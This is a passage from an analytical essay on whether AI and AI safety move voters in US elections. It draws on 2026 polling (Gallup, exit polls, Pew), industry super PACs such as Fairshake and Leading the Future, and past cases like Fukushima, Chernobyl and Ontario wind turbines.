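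Arnold also describes how congressional leaders protect members from this danger by burying a risky decision in a large bill. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. When Senator Marsha Blackburn forced a separate vote on the ban, the Senate removed it by 99 to 1. The one senator who voted to keep it, Thom Tillis, had announced days earlier that he wouldn't run again. Governors and state attorneys general of both parties had also lobbied against the ban, and senators had little reason to defend it once it was sure to lose, so the 99 votes overstate how much they feared voters. Still, almost nobody in the Senate wanted to be on record for the ban, even though very few Americans were voting on AI in 2025.

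### Why business tends to win while an issue is obscure

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters take an interest in these rules, and company managers usually got the ones they wanted. Managers had less control over the rules on executive pay, which angers the public. In the last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, he concludes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". By salience he means how much the public cares about an issue, which is broader than how much the issue affects their votes.

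In Culpepper's account, managers get this influence from lobbying and from legislators' deference to their expertise, much more than from campaign donations. This matters for AI because the most important rules are technical. If a law required companies to test for "dangerous capabilities", someone would have to decide which capabilities count, how to test for them and what result is bad enough to stop a release. The companies employ many of the people who can answer these questions, so they could write most of the testing standard even if they lost every election they spent money on.

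In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), Culpepper finds that this kind of influence has survived the rise of populism, though business now has a harder time exerting it. Populist politicians attack experts, and companies disagree with one another more openly. AI companies, for example, have rival super PAC networks.

But publicity doesn't always defeat business. Swiss voters went against business in a referendum on executive pay, but business defeated an inheritance tax by persuading people that the tax would destroy small firms. Culpepper also stresses that the public can follow only a few issues at once. A town fighting over a data centre may not notice a testing standard, and a small group of committed people would then be the only voters watching it.

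### Is there a minority that votes on AI?

AI's low rank in polls doesn't rule out a committed minority. In Gallup's surveys from 2017, fewer than 0.5% of Americans named abortion as the country's main problem, fewer than 2% named guns and fewer than 3% named the environment. The 1% who gave a computer or technology answer in September 2026 is in the same range. Pollsters evidently can't detect single-issue voters with the most-important-problem question, so evidence of them has to come from membership, turnout and donations.

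The National Rifle Association (NRA), the largest gun-rights group, had about 4 million members in 2012, equal to roughly 3% of the votes cast for president that year. In a House district where 250,000 people vote, the same proportion would be 7,500 people. Not all members vote on guns alone, and many gun-rights voters never join, so membership is only a rough measure of how many people vote on the issue. To have the same influence, a group campaigning for AI safety would need thousands of voters in a typical district who would leave their party over AI safety.

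So far, AI safety advocates have clearly shown only that they can raise money, and much of it comes from one source. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Public First Action, part of the Public First network, had raised $80 million before the midterms, half of it from Anthropic. A $40 million gift from a company adds no voters, and the company can stop giving at any time. On the other side, OpenAI's Greg Brockman backed out of giving a further $25 million to Leading the Future's network in September, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which cites the *New York Times*.

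In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people. More than 100,000 people signed it, which suggests wider support, but they came from many countries, and signing a statement is much easier than abandoning one's party. The people who collected signatures against data centres showed commitment at the local level, although many of them do not object to AI itself.

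AI safety groups could find out how many committed voters they have. American states keep files of who voted in each election, though not of how they voted, and campaigns routinely match their membership lists to these files. A group could check whether its members vote more often than neighbours of the same age and party, especially in primaries, where a few thousand votes are more likely to change the result. It could count how many people give it $20 a month. To learn whether members would cross party lines, it could survey them before and after an election in which the candidates disagreed about AI.

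Few ordinary people seem likely to choose a candidate because she promises light regulation of AI, so a small minority of AI safety voters may face almost no opposing minority, which would make it more powerful. In this respect AI is more like the environment than like abortion. If nobody opposed them, AI safety voters with a weight of 4 would need to be only 3% of the electorate to sway the senator in the example near an election. But the weight is invented, and the environmental movement, which had the same advantage and decades to recruit members, moved Republican senators by only about two points.

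The same design could eventually test directly for a minority that votes on AI. When the Senate votes on AI bills in 2027 and 2028, researchers could check whether senators who face re-election in 2028 vote differently from those whose terms end later, and whether the gap is larger in states where AI safety groups have many members. A gap of the same size in every state might instead reflect fear of super PAC money.

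### Fairshake and the threat of spending

Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, tried to frighten politicians in 2024 without having many voters behind it. Fortune (2024) reported that Fairshake and its affiliates had over $85 million to spend, more than the super PACs of the NRA and Everytown for Gun Safety, a gun control group, combined. More than half of the money that crypto super PACs had raised by May came directly from corporations, according to Public Citizen's *Cryptobros United* (2024).

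The cryptocurrency industry's first well-known target was Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman running in California's Senate primary. The industry spent $10 million in that race and then held up her defeat as a warning to other candidates (Bloomberg, *Crypto Titans Threaten to Unleash War Chest on Hostile Lawmakers*, 2024). The ads against her did not mention cryptocurrency. Porter finished about 16 points behind the second-placed candidate, so she would probably have lost anyway. But her defeat could still deter other politicians if they thought the ads might have caused it.

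Deterrence of this kind works when

*q* × *L* > *g*

where *q* is a candidate's chance of becoming a target, *L* is the share of the vote she would then lose, and *g* is what she gains by criticizing the industry. Suppose she has a 10% chance of being a target and would lose 3% of the vote if she were. The expected loss is 0.3%. In 2024 few voters cared about cryptocurrency, so criticizing it might have gained her 0.1%, and the sensible course was to keep quiet. Fairshake could discourage hundreds of candidates this way while paying for ads against only a few.

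It also helped to defeat Sherrod Brown, the Ohio senator who chaired the Banking Committee and distrusted cryptocurrency. One of its affiliates spent $40.13 million to support his opponent, according to Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* Brown lost by less than four points in a state that Trump won easily, so the state's Republican lean is enough to explain the loss. Ackley reported for Bloomberg Government that when Brown ran again in 2026, his campaign said he would "keep an open mind" about crypto. This change of tone is better evidence of deterrence than his defeat.

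Leading the Future copied the method for AI. Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, used to be Fairshake's spokesman, and the network has separate arms to support Democrats and Republicans (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, told *Wired* that the aim was to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding AI safety.

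But AI companies are much better known and more disliked than crypto companies were in 2024. In 2026, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do more harm than good, according to the NBC exit poll cited in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. When the public dislikes an industry, a candidate gains more votes by criticizing it and loses fewer to attack ads, because she can tell people who paid for them. If the gain in the example rises to 0.5% and the loss from the ads falls to 2%, the expected loss is only 0.2%, less than the gain, so she should speak up and might even welcome the attack.

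Fairshake had setbacks in 2026. In September, Senate Democrats blocked the crypto industry's main bill when the election was weeks away and Fairshake had money ready to spend. CNA's *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* reports that crypto groups spent more than $60 million against Brown, who won decisively, and that some progressive Democrats attacked their primary opponents for their crypto ties.

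These failures don't prove that deterrence has stopped working. The national swing to the Democrats was large enough to elect Brown by itself. Fairshake still won 29 of the 34 races it spent on in that early count, although only three of the six House candidates who received $1 million or more had won. Both AI networks largely stayed out of contested general elections, but the threat of an expensive primary remains. The candidates it deters are the hardest to count because they never say anything that would make them a target.

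### If the majority stops being indifferent

The main objection to the theory is that a minority wins only while its opponents don't care enough to vote on the issue. In the gun example, the majority was 86% of the electorate and gave the issue a weight of zero. If all of them want gun control and their weight rises to 0.33, about a twelfth of the weight that gun-rights voters give the issue, the majority's pull is 0.86 × 0.33 = 0.28, which cancels the minority's whole advantage. If their weight rises any higher, the senator should follow the majority.

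Many voters already give AI some weight, if their answers to Pew are accurate. This is mostly a problem for the AI companies, because the majority leans towards regulation. In a Gallup survey that Gold cites, 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. A minority that asks for modest rules would probably gain if the public paid more attention, but one that wanted to halt AI development might not, because people who use AI at work or have their savings in technology shares could start voting against a halt.

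Defenders of the theory reply that majorities are very hard to mobilize. *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?* (2025) measured the positions of 14,585 state legislators on gun bills over twelve years. After 53 mass shootings, legislators with a shooting in or near their district showed no detectable change, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out all but small shifts. If murders close to home don't change how legislators vote, general worry about AI may not either. But the finding doesn't show that legislators feared gun owners. In interviews, California legislators described pressure from their own party's leaders, which could keep their positions fixed however their constituents felt.

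Congress did pass a gun law in June 2022, when the Uvalde shooting had briefly made guns a top issue for voters. Fifteen Republican senators voted for it, only two of whom were running for re-election that November. The law tightened checks on buyers under 21 but did not include the wider background checks that 90% of Americans had supported after Sandy Hook.

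## What polls on the importance of AI measure

When Gallup asked Americans in September 2026 to name the country's main problem, 1% gave an answer about computers or technology. In the exit poll two months later, 23% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33% called them a "major" factor. Both figures can be accurate because the pollsters asked different questions. Most of the gap comes from whether people had to choose between AI and other issues.

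### What Gallup and the exit poll asked

Gallup asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The interviewer doesn't read out a list of options, and people can give more than one answer. Gallup then sorts the answers into categories, one of which is "advancement of computers/technology".

Tables from Gallup (2026) and its running record of the question cover November 2025 to September 2026. The technology answer reached 1% in December, April, August and September, and stayed below 0.5% in the other seven months. Gallup interviews about 1,000 adults each time, so 1% is roughly ten people, and one extra person can turn a reading below 0.5% into a published 1%. The series therefore shows that very few people think of AI first, but not whether mentions of AI were slowly rising.

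Some concern about AI is probably counted under other categories. Gallup might put "AI is taking our jobs" under unemployment, and a complaint about a data centre's use of power under energy. But in September it recorded only 1% for unemployment and less than 0.5% for energy, so even if all of those answers had been about AI, the total would have been below 3%. Two larger categories could include more concern about AI. The government and poor leadership, the most common answer at 30%, may include anger at officials who approve data centres, and the cost of living, at 13%, would include electricity bills.

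More people named the cost of living after the election than in September, when 13% did. Gallup interviewed 1,002 adults from 4 to 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Satisfaction With Country's Direction Falls to 18% in Gallup Poll* (2026). Scripps News' *Democrats get post-election boost as Americans remain negative on economy* reports that 20% named inflation or the cost of living, matching the highest reading in more than 40 years, and 16% named the economy in general.

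The exit poll, which the polling firm SSRS ran for the Associated Press (AP) and six other news organizations, was much bigger. According to the AP story in Boston 25 News (2026), about 80,000 voters in all 50 states took part, nearly all of them between 22 October and 3 November, and the margin of sampling error was 0.6 percentage points. Several networks paid for the same interviews, so matching figures from NBC and CBS are one result published twice.

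"Exit poll" is also a slightly misleading name, because the poll combines interviews at polling places with thousands done before election day. SSRS later adjusts the early numbers to match the official results, so figures from election night can move a little, though not by enough to affect anything below. *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump* (Edwards-Levy, 2025) explains this method, which SSRS had also used a year earlier.

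Voters went through a list of subjects and said how much each had mattered to their vote.

| Subject | Crucial | Crucial or major |
|---|---|---|
| Government corruption | about half | 90% |
| Cost of living | about half | 89% |
| AI and data centres | 23% | 56% |

The right-hand column adds up to 235%, so voters on average called more than two of these three subjects crucial or major. The list also included the war in Iran and immigration enforcement.

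SSRS separately asked voters for the single top issue facing the country. About four in ten chose the economy and three in ten the state of democracy. Around one in ten chose immigration or healthcare, and few chose foreign policy or crime. AI isn't among the six answers the AP reported. If the poll didn't offer it as an answer, voters who considered AI the top issue had to choose a different one.

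Other polls with fixed lists also can't measure concern about a new issue until the pollster adds it. The regular poll that YouGov runs for *The Economist* asks people for their most important issue. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026), published in late October, reports that inflation had led for four years and had just reached its highest share. The list YouGov used in 2025 had about fifteen issues and did not include AI.

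### The same issue in four formats

Comparing AI with an established issue across the same kinds of question shows how much the format matters. For its *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), Echelon Insights asked voters to pick the biggest issue facing the country, and then the second biggest, from a list of 16 that included AI. The table combines the results with Gallup's September figures and those from Pew's October survey, which covered healthcare costs and AI's role in the economy.

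| What people had to do | Healthcare | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Name the main problem without a list (Gallup) | 3% | 1% |
| Pick the biggest of 16 issues (Echelon Insights) | 4% | 1% |
| Pick the biggest two of 16 issues (Echelon Insights) | 13% | 4% |
| Say whether they are very concerned (Pew) | 69% | 50% |

Healthcare is very unlikely to have gone from a trivial issue to a dominant one between June and October. When Rowland's pollster let registered voters choose three issues from 21, 28% chose healthcare. That share falls between the third and fourth rows of the table, about where one would expect it.

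The gap between AI and healthcare also depends on the question. When people have to pick one or two issues, AI's share is between a quarter and a third of healthcare's. When they rate their concern about each issue, it is nearly three-quarters. Ratings make issues look more alike than choices do, which particularly favors issues in the middle or lower part of the list.

### Forgetting about AI explains little

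Gallup's figure may be low partly because people find it easier to recognize an issue on a list than to recall one unprompted. Someone who is worried about AI might not think of it during a telephone interview.

Few voters choose AI even when a pollster lists it as an answer, which suggests that forgetting is not the main cause. In Echelon's June poll, 1% of voters chose AI from a list as the biggest issue. The same question in Puck's *May 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) gave 2%, with another 2% choosing AI second. Navigator Research also got 1% in competitive districts in May. All of these results are close to Gallup's.

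Gallup interviews all adults, while the exit poll covers only people who vote. That doesn't explain their different results either, because Echelon and Puck surveyed voters and still got 1% and 2%.

AI was in the news a great deal over the summer and autumn, and there was a campaign about data centres, so part of the gap between June and November could be a real increase. But Gallup still measured 1% in August and September, and a rise from 1% to 23% in two months would be extraordinary for any issue other than a war.

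### Ratings don't force a choice

The lack of a trade-off in rating questions explains much more. Suppose a voter's decision depends 50% on the cost of living, 25% on corruption, 15% on healthcare and 10% on AI, and she calls any issue above 8% "very important". She would rate all four issues very important, but would name the cost of living if asked to pick the most important one.

If every voter were like her, all of them would rate AI as important and none would choose it in the question that allows one answer. Both results would be accurate, but neither would show that AI has a weight of 10%. The single-choice question measures how many people put AI first, and the rating measures how many people place it above some personal threshold, which may be low.

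Most people seem to have a low threshold for calling an issue a serious concern. In Pew Research Center's October survey, 73% were very concerned about the price of food and consumer goods, 69% about healthcare costs and 66% about housing. The survey also covered gas and energy, jobs, the stock market and AI. The shares for all seven issues add up to 401%, so the average person was very concerned about four of them. Pew's work on national problems shows the same pattern. *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (Shepard, 2026) reports that Americans considered all three to be big problems in May. Yet in October only 13% of registered voters put the national debt and government spending among their top three issues.

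"Crucial" is a somewhat stricter standard than "very concerned", since the share falls from 50% to 23%. But about half of all voters called corruption crucial, and about half called the cost of living crucial. Voters could call every subject crucial, so the 23% includes those who did, along with anyone who voted on AI alone.

SSRS could use the answers it already has to work out how many of the 23% of voters who called AI and data centres crucial also called other issues crucial. If 20 of the 23 percentage points came from voters who also called corruption or the cost of living crucial, at most about 3% of voters might have voted mainly on AI and data centres, which is close to the single-choice polls' results. If half of the 23% called nothing else crucial, the single-choice polls would have missed an important group of voters. Publishing this breakdown would do more to settle the disagreement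 than another poll of 80,000 people.

### One item covers two subjects

The exit-poll item also isn't only about AI. News organizations that worked from the same interviews describe it differently. CBS News and the AP say "AI data centers", the Cato Institute says AI and data centres, and Nazzaro and Frazin, citing the NBC version in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, say only "data centers".

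These descriptions would lead people to think about different things. A voter who hears "AI and data centres" can say it was crucial because of either one, so the share who say this should be at least as high as the share for AI alone. That would make 23% a ceiling on the share for AI alone. If she hears "AI data centres" instead, she might fear losing control of AI but have no opinion about the buildings, and reasonably say it was a minor factor. The 23% would then be little evidence of how many voters considered AI crucial, and the true share could be higher or lower.

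In the same poll, 76% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Opposition is so widespread that complaints about noise, water and electricity could account for the 23% even without distrust of AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent people's fear of being replaced by AI and losing their livelihoods. He may be right about many voters, but the item can't confirm it, because someone afraid of losing her job and someone annoyed by the noise give the same answer.

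Pollsters normally separate views on two issues like these by splitting the sample at random. They would ask a third of the voters about "artificial intelligence", a third about "data centres" and a third about both together. With 80,000 respondents, each group would have more than 26,000 people, so even small differences would be clear. If AI alone got 8%, data centres alone got 21% and the combined item got 23%, most of the published figure would reflect views on data centres.

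### A problem is different from a reason to vote

Gallup's question mixes together how important an issue is to people and how badly things are going on it at the moment. Christopher Wlezien described this flaw in a 2005 article, "On the Salience of Political Issues: The Problem with 'Most Important Problem'". Someone may care more about national defence than about any other issue but never name it, because she thinks the armed forces are doing well.

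Wlezien compared changes over time in how often Americans named the economy and foreign affairs with actual conditions. More people named the economy when it was weak, and more named foreign affairs when the country's security seemed threatened. Most of the variation reflected how serious the problem was, so a rise in the number of people naming an issue was poor evidence that they had started to give it more weight in general.

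Gallup's open question about the country's most important problem can understate how much an issue matters to voters. Only 9% of Americans named any economic problem in September 2020, and 14% did in October. In the exit polls that November, 35% of voters chose the economy as the issue that mattered most to their vote for president, more than chose any other issue. The pandemic and Donald Trump's record were crowding out other answers to Gallup, and many people who were satisfied with the economy evidently still voted on it.

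The problems that people name in polls can change quickly with conditions. Gasoline prices rose by 9.1% in September 2026. The share of Americans who named fuel or oil prices as the main problem rose from 4% that month to 7% in October, then fell to 3% in November. The weight that people give to energy policy is unlikely to have nearly doubled and then more than halved in ten weeks.

People can also vote on an issue that they don't consider the country's biggest problem. A woman who has voted on abortion all her life, for example, can believe that inflation is the biggest problem this year.

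For AI, the word "today" in Gallup's question probably matters too. Someone who expects AI systems to become dangerous in ten years and wants Congress to act now could honestly name inflation as today's biggest problem. The open question is therefore least suited to measuring the concern of people who worry about long-term risks. Wlezien's criticism still doesn't support the claim that AI was a leading issue, because Echelon asked for the biggest "issue" instead of the biggest "problem" and only 1% named AI.

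### Whether people know what they vote on

The exit poll at least included a direct question about the vote. But the answers are reliable only if people can report how much an issue influenced them, and there is good reason to doubt that they can.

Thomas Leeper and Joshua Robison examined the assumption in a 2020 article, "More Important, but for What Exactly?". If importance ratings measure the weight *w* in the distance model, a voter's agreement with a candidate on an issue should predict her vote better when she rates the issue as important. For example, among people who call AI crucial, those who want strict rules might be 30 percentage points more likely than those who oppose them to choose the stricter candidate. Among people who call AI unimportant, the gap should be much smaller, perhaps five points. If the gap is about 30 points in both groups, the rating does not measure the weight.

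Using survey and experimental data from the United States, Leeper and Robison found that ratings of importance made little difference to how strongly people's issue positions were related to their choice of candidate. This conflicts with Krosnick's finding that members of an issue public give more weight to their issue. The disagreement may be partly statistical, because detecting a difference between two groups in the strength of a relationship takes a much larger sample than detecting the relationship itself. Krosnick's finding is also about a small, unusually committed group, whereas Leeper and Robison's is about importance ratings in general.

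People may also understand the question differently from the researcher. A voter asked how important AI was to her vote may instead answer how important she thinks AI is to the country, how much she has heard about it lately, or how angry she is, and a voter who is angry about everything may readily answer "crucial".

Chris Hanretty, Benjamin Lauderdale and Nick Vivyan measured the importance of issues without asking people about it. For "A Choice-Based Measure of Issue Importance in the Electorate" (2020), they asked British respondents for their positions on 34 issues, then ran a candidate-choice experiment in which respondents chose between invented candidates whose positions varied at random. Each choice required respondents to accept some disagreement with the candidate they picked, and the disagreements they accepted showed which issues mattered less to them.

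A voter who wants strict AI rules and lower taxes might have to choose between a candidate who agrees with her only on AI and one who agrees with her only on taxes. If 70% of people with her views choose the candidate who agrees with them on taxes, taxes matter more to them than AI. By collecting many such choices with different combinations of issues, the researchers can estimate a weight for each issue.

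The method found that British voters attached a good deal of importance to the death penalty, which the main parties don't argue about and which people rarely name as the country's main problem. In general, issues that divide social liberals from social conservatives mattered more to voters than economic ones, although the economy usually ranks far higher in ordinary polls.

A similar experiment would suit AI well because it can detect how much weight voters give an issue even if the parties have barely contested it. A high weight for AI would mean that voters might respond if candidates took clearly different positions. It wouldn't mean that they had based their votes on AI in 2026, because participants in the experiment know exactly where the candidates stand and real voters often don't.

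The method also works only for position issues. Human control of AI is a shared goal, so a researcher would have to turn it into specific proposals, such as compulsory tests before release, and would then be measuring the weight voters give to those proposals.

### Why AI voters favoured the Democrats

In the exit poll, voters who called AI and data centres crucial backed Democrats for the House by 66% to 31%, a lead of 35 percentage points. That lead alone does not show that the issue won votes for Democrats, because they were also winning among voters in general. They led by 54% to 42% in the Strength In Numbers/Verasight poll, a rough substitute for the national House vote. The lead among the AI group was 23 points bigger than that.

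The 23-point difference still needs an explanation, but it is less puzzling when the percentages are calculated for each party's voters. The 66 to 31 split for Democrats among AI voters means that 28% of Democratic voters and 17% of Republican voters called AI and data centres crucial. If 23% of voters called the subject crucial and 66% of them voted Democratic, that 66% makes up 15.2% of the electorate. Dividing this by the Democrats' 54% share gives 28%, and the same calculation for Republicans gives 17%.

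Before the election, Pew found that 54% of Democratic candidates' supporters and 34% of Republican candidates' supporters called AI very important to their vote. In both the Pew survey and the exit poll, Democrats were about 1.6 times as likely as Republicans to choose the top answer, so the exit-poll split shows little that wasn't already known about who rates AI as important.

Democrats also gave high ratings to most other issues in 2026. Saad reports that they placed more importance than Republicans on most of the issues in Gallup's October list. The exceptions were immigration and crime, on which the parties were close, according to UA.News. CBS News reports in its overview of the exit poll that people voting for Democrats were particularly likely to be angry about how things were going. Voters who are angry at the party in power have a reason to rate every issue as crucial.

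In the exit poll, most voters who called corruption crucial also backed Democrats, while about four in ten backed Republicans. The AI group was somewhat more Democratic. This could be a sign that AI had an effect of its own, but about half of all voters called corruption crucial, and a group that large can't differ from the whole electorate as much as the AI group could, at 23% of voters.

A simple calculation shows what goes wrong if one treats these splits as effects. Suppose one credits an issue with

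share of voters × (lead in the group − national lead)

For AI and data centres this is 0.23 × (35 − 12), or about 5 percentage points of the Democrats' national lead. Roughly 30% of voters chose the state of democracy as the top issue, and they backed Democrats by about 80% to 20%. The same calculation for that issue gives 0.30 × (60 − 12), or about 14 points, which is more than the Democrats' entire 12-point lead before counting corruption, AI or the cost of living. People who already disliked Trump chose democracy as their top issue, so their answers can't be added up as votes that the issue produced.

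The same could have happened with AI, because the 66% could include at least three kinds of voter. Some may be lifelong Democrats who dislike technology billionaires and call AI crucial, but would have voted Democratic anyway. Others may have already chosen Sherrod Brown and then picked up his concern about data centres during the campaign, as Lenz's work would suggest. Others may have left the Republicans because of data centres or AI.

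A better test would compare people who voted for Trump in 2024 and called the same number of other subjects crucial in 2026. That would remove most of the difference between angry voters and contented ones. If 14% of those who also called AI crucial voted for a Democrat, compared with 9% of those who didn't, AI and data centres could plausibly explain at most the extra five points, because some of these people would have settled on a Democrat before they started to care about AI.

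### Readings outside the United States

Polls in other countries have the same problems of format, and their figures aren't directly comparable with Gallup's or with each other. In Britain, the Ipsos Issues Index asks people to name the most important issue facing the country, and then other important issues, without showing them a list. It publishes the combined share, so an issue can score well even if few people name it first. If 5% of people named AI in that index, the result would be less impressive than 5% in Gallup's American series, where the answers in September added up to only 133%.

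The Standard Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular survey of all EU member states, asks people to choose two issues facing their country from a list. As of 2025, the list included rising prices, health, immigration and housing, but not AI. A respondent who worried mainly about AI would have had to choose something else, like the American voters who picked their top issue in the exit poll.

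The broadest international evidence comes from Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), a survey of adults in 107 countries and areas about their country's most pressing problem. Respondents most often named the economy, work, governance and safety. In February, Gallup presented the results as evidence that daily experience shapes national concerns more than outside indicators do. This fits the American pattern, in which prices or the economy top most fixed lists of issues and AI does best when pollsters connect it to a nearby building or the economy. But in countries where AI starts to replace many workers, concern about it may first appear under work instead of technology.

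## How earlier technology issues fared at elections

Past votes on other technologies are better evidence of how AI might fare at elections than polls about AI are. The cases differ in how visible the harm was, whether the parties disagreed, whom voters could blame and what effect the vote had.

### Fukushima and Baden-Württemberg

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan. Sixteen days later, the German state of Baden-Württemberg elected a new parliament. The conservative Christian Democratic Union (CDU), which had led the state for 58 years, lost power to the Greens and the Social Democrats (SPD). Winfried Kretschmann became the first Green to head a German state government.

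The parties offered a clear choice on nuclear power. As Gabriel and Kornelius (2011) describe in *Die baden-württembergische Landtagswahl vom 27. März 2011*, the CDU and its partner, the Free Democrats (FDP), wanted to keep reactors running until other energy sources could replace them, while the SPD and the Greens wanted to close them as soon as possible. The CDU's state premier, Stefan Mappus, had campaigned so hard for nuclear power that he demanded the dismissal of a CDU federal minister who disagreed. After the accident, nuclear power became by far the most important campaign issue. Chancellor Angela Merkel, also of the CDU, reversed her policy, and Mappus lost credibility by following her.

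Potrafke and Wüthrich (2020), in *Green governments*, compare the polls on either side of the accident.

| | CDU and FDP | SPD and Greens | Greens alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll, 10–12 March | 48% | 43% | 21% |
| Poll, 14–17 March | 44.5% | 46% | 24% |
| Election, 27 March | 44.3% | 47.3% | 24.2% |

The SPD and Greens went from five points behind to three points ahead, a change of about eight points. The accident decided who governed if it caused more than three of those points, and Potrafke and Wüthrich conclude that it did.

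They are probably right, but the polls are less conclusive than they look. German state polls usually sample about 1,000 people, which gives a margin of error of about six points on the lead. Two other pollsters also had the SPD and Greens ahead just before the election, so the lead was real. The size of the earlier deficit is less certain, and the first poll in the table partly overlapped with the accident.

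Fukushima also explains only a small part of the Greens' rise. They had won 11.7% in 2006, and most pollsters already had them above 20% before the accident. Gabriel and Kornelius warn against attributing the result to a single cause. Mappus was unpopular, and a plan to rebuild Stuttgart's main railway station had led to months of protests, during which police used water cannon. Just before the election, 57% of eligible voters said it was time for other parties to govern.

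Rhineland-Palatinate voted on the same day and had no such station. The Greens' share of the vote there rose from less than 5% in 2006 to 15.4%, according to AICGS's *A Green Future?* (2011). This suggests a cause beyond Stuttgart, although the Greens had been gaining support across Germany for about a year. But the SPD already led Rhineland-Palatinate and kept its premier. The accident may well have moved a few percent of the vote in both states, but it changed the government only in the one where the race was already close.

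The CDU lost power even though it received about 195,000 more votes than in 2006. Turnout rose by nearly 13 percentage points, and the Greens gained about 743,000 votes. A government can therefore lose an election because an issue brings its opponents to the polls, even if few of its supporters desert it.

### What Merkel's reversal did

Merkel's change of policy hurt Mappus, but it seems to have helped her party in the rest of Germany. *Avoiding vote loss by changing policy positions* (Meyer and Schoen, 2015) used surveys that asked people to place themselves and the parties on a scale from −5 (close all reactors immediately) to +5 (build more). Between mid-2010 and the days after the accident, the average supporter of the CDU or its Bavarian sister party, the CSU, moved from +1.46 to −1.34. If the two parties had kept their position, many of their supporters would have been closer to the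 opposition.

Meyer and Schoen used a version of the distance model to estimate what would have happened in that case, keeping voters' new opinions but putting the parties back where their supporters had placed them in 2010. Between 9% and 14% of CDU/CSU supporters would have chosen another party. Meyer and Schoen put this loss at 1% to 2% of all vote intentions, but it may have been slightly more, since these supporters made up about a fifth of the respondents, and 9% to 14% of a fifth is roughly 2% to 3%.

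In May, about 60% of CDU/CSU supporters believed the reversal was genuine, compared with about 12% of opposition supporters. It didn't need to convince opponents, because the aim was to keep the party's own voters. By the 2013 federal election, the main parties all accepted the end of nuclear power, so voters could no longer choose between them on that issue.

Blumenberg and Faas (2017) describe how Kretschmann's government in Baden-Württemberg later won over voters from other parties, including the CDU. The Greens won again in 2016, long after the accident had left the news. Yet Potrafke and Wüthrich found no evidence that his first government reduced carbon dioxide emissions, and they estimate that the share of wind power was lower than it would have been without a Green-led government.

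### Chernobyl and the Dutch election of 1986

The Dutch election of 1986 was a good test of whether a nuclear accident shortly before an election is enough to move votes. The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April, and the Dutch voted on 21 May. Radioactive fallout reached the Netherlands, and the government told farmers to keep their cows indoors. Labour campaigned on scrapping the nuclear programme, while Prime Minister Ruud Lubbers's centre-right coalition had planned new reactors.

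The coalition won 81 of the 150 seats, the same number as in 1982. Labour gained five seats, but the smaller left-wing parties that also opposed nuclear power lost five between them. The Christian Science Monitor's *Landslide win in Dutch vote* (1986) reported that economic recovery and reform of the welfare state mattered more to voters. In a viewer poll after a televised debate, 50% said Lubbers had won and 20% chose the Labour leader.

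Lenz included this election in *Follow the Leader?* and found little sign that people moved to the parties that already shared their opinion. The seat totals fit his conclusion, though Lubbers might have won by more without the accident. Polls taken on 16 and 17 May had suggested that the coalition could well lose its majority, according to *The influence of opinion polls on the outcome of the May 1986* (de Hond, 1986). De Hond, who was one of the pollsters, attributes the whole difference between the polls and the result to Lubbers's own party. Some voters may have considered leaving it and then returned, for reasons that may have had nothing to do with Chernobyl.

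The politicians in charge probably explain much of the contrast with Baden-Württemberg. Lubbers was popular, and his government put its plans for new reactors on hold after the accident. Mappus was unpopular and closely associated with nuclear power, so his change of mind looked forced.

West Germany's election of January 1987 also shows that a party can be the most trusted on the main issue and still win few votes. In *Science Looms Large In German Elections*, Williams describes a poll that put the environment ahead of unemployment and the economy as the main issue. The Greens were the most trusted party on it, at 34%, followed by the CDU at 26% and the SPD at 21%. But the Greens won only 8.3% of the vote, up from 5.6% in 1983, and Chancellor Helmut Kohl's coalition stayed in office. Kohl had created an environment ministry soon after Chernobyl, which gave worried conservatives a reason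 to stay with him.

*The Political Fallout of Chernobyl* (Koenig, 2015) compared West German counties at different distances from the nearest nuclear plant and found a pro-nuclear response to the accident in counties close to a plant. The response was stronger in counties that voted later and so had more time to think. Koenig attributes this partly to voters weighing the economic benefits of nuclear power against the actual risk of an accident. In Sweden, by contrast, areas that received more fallout were more likely to support the Greens in 1988, when the party first entered parliament.

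### Wind turbines in Ontario

The best measurement of how a technology affects votes concerns wind turbines in Ontario, Canada. In 2009 the province's Liberal government guaranteed developers a good price for wind power and took away towns' authority to block projects. More than 50 groups formed to oppose the turbines. Both of the Liberals' main rivals promised to scrap the guaranteed price, so people near a turbine knew whom to blame and how to vote against the policy in the autumn 2011 provincial election.

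*Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy* (Stokes 2015), a thesis that became a journal article in 2016, follows 6,186 precincts, with an average of 350 voters each, through the elections of 2003, 2007 and 2011. Following the same precincts removes lasting differences between them, such as how conservative they are, from the comparison. The Liberal share of the vote fell by 4 to 5 percentage points more in precincts with a proposed turbine than in those without one, and by 8 to 10 points more where turbines were already running.

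This comparison could still mislead if developers chose places that were already turning against the Liberals. Stokes therefore compared precincts by wind strength, because developers prefer windy sites and wind is unlikely to affect votes except through turbines. If windier precincts turned against the Liberals, and only after developers arrived, turbines are the likely reason. The estimated loss within three kilometres of a proposed turbine was about 8 points. As a check, she applied the same method to the 2003 election, before the policy existed, and found no significant effect.

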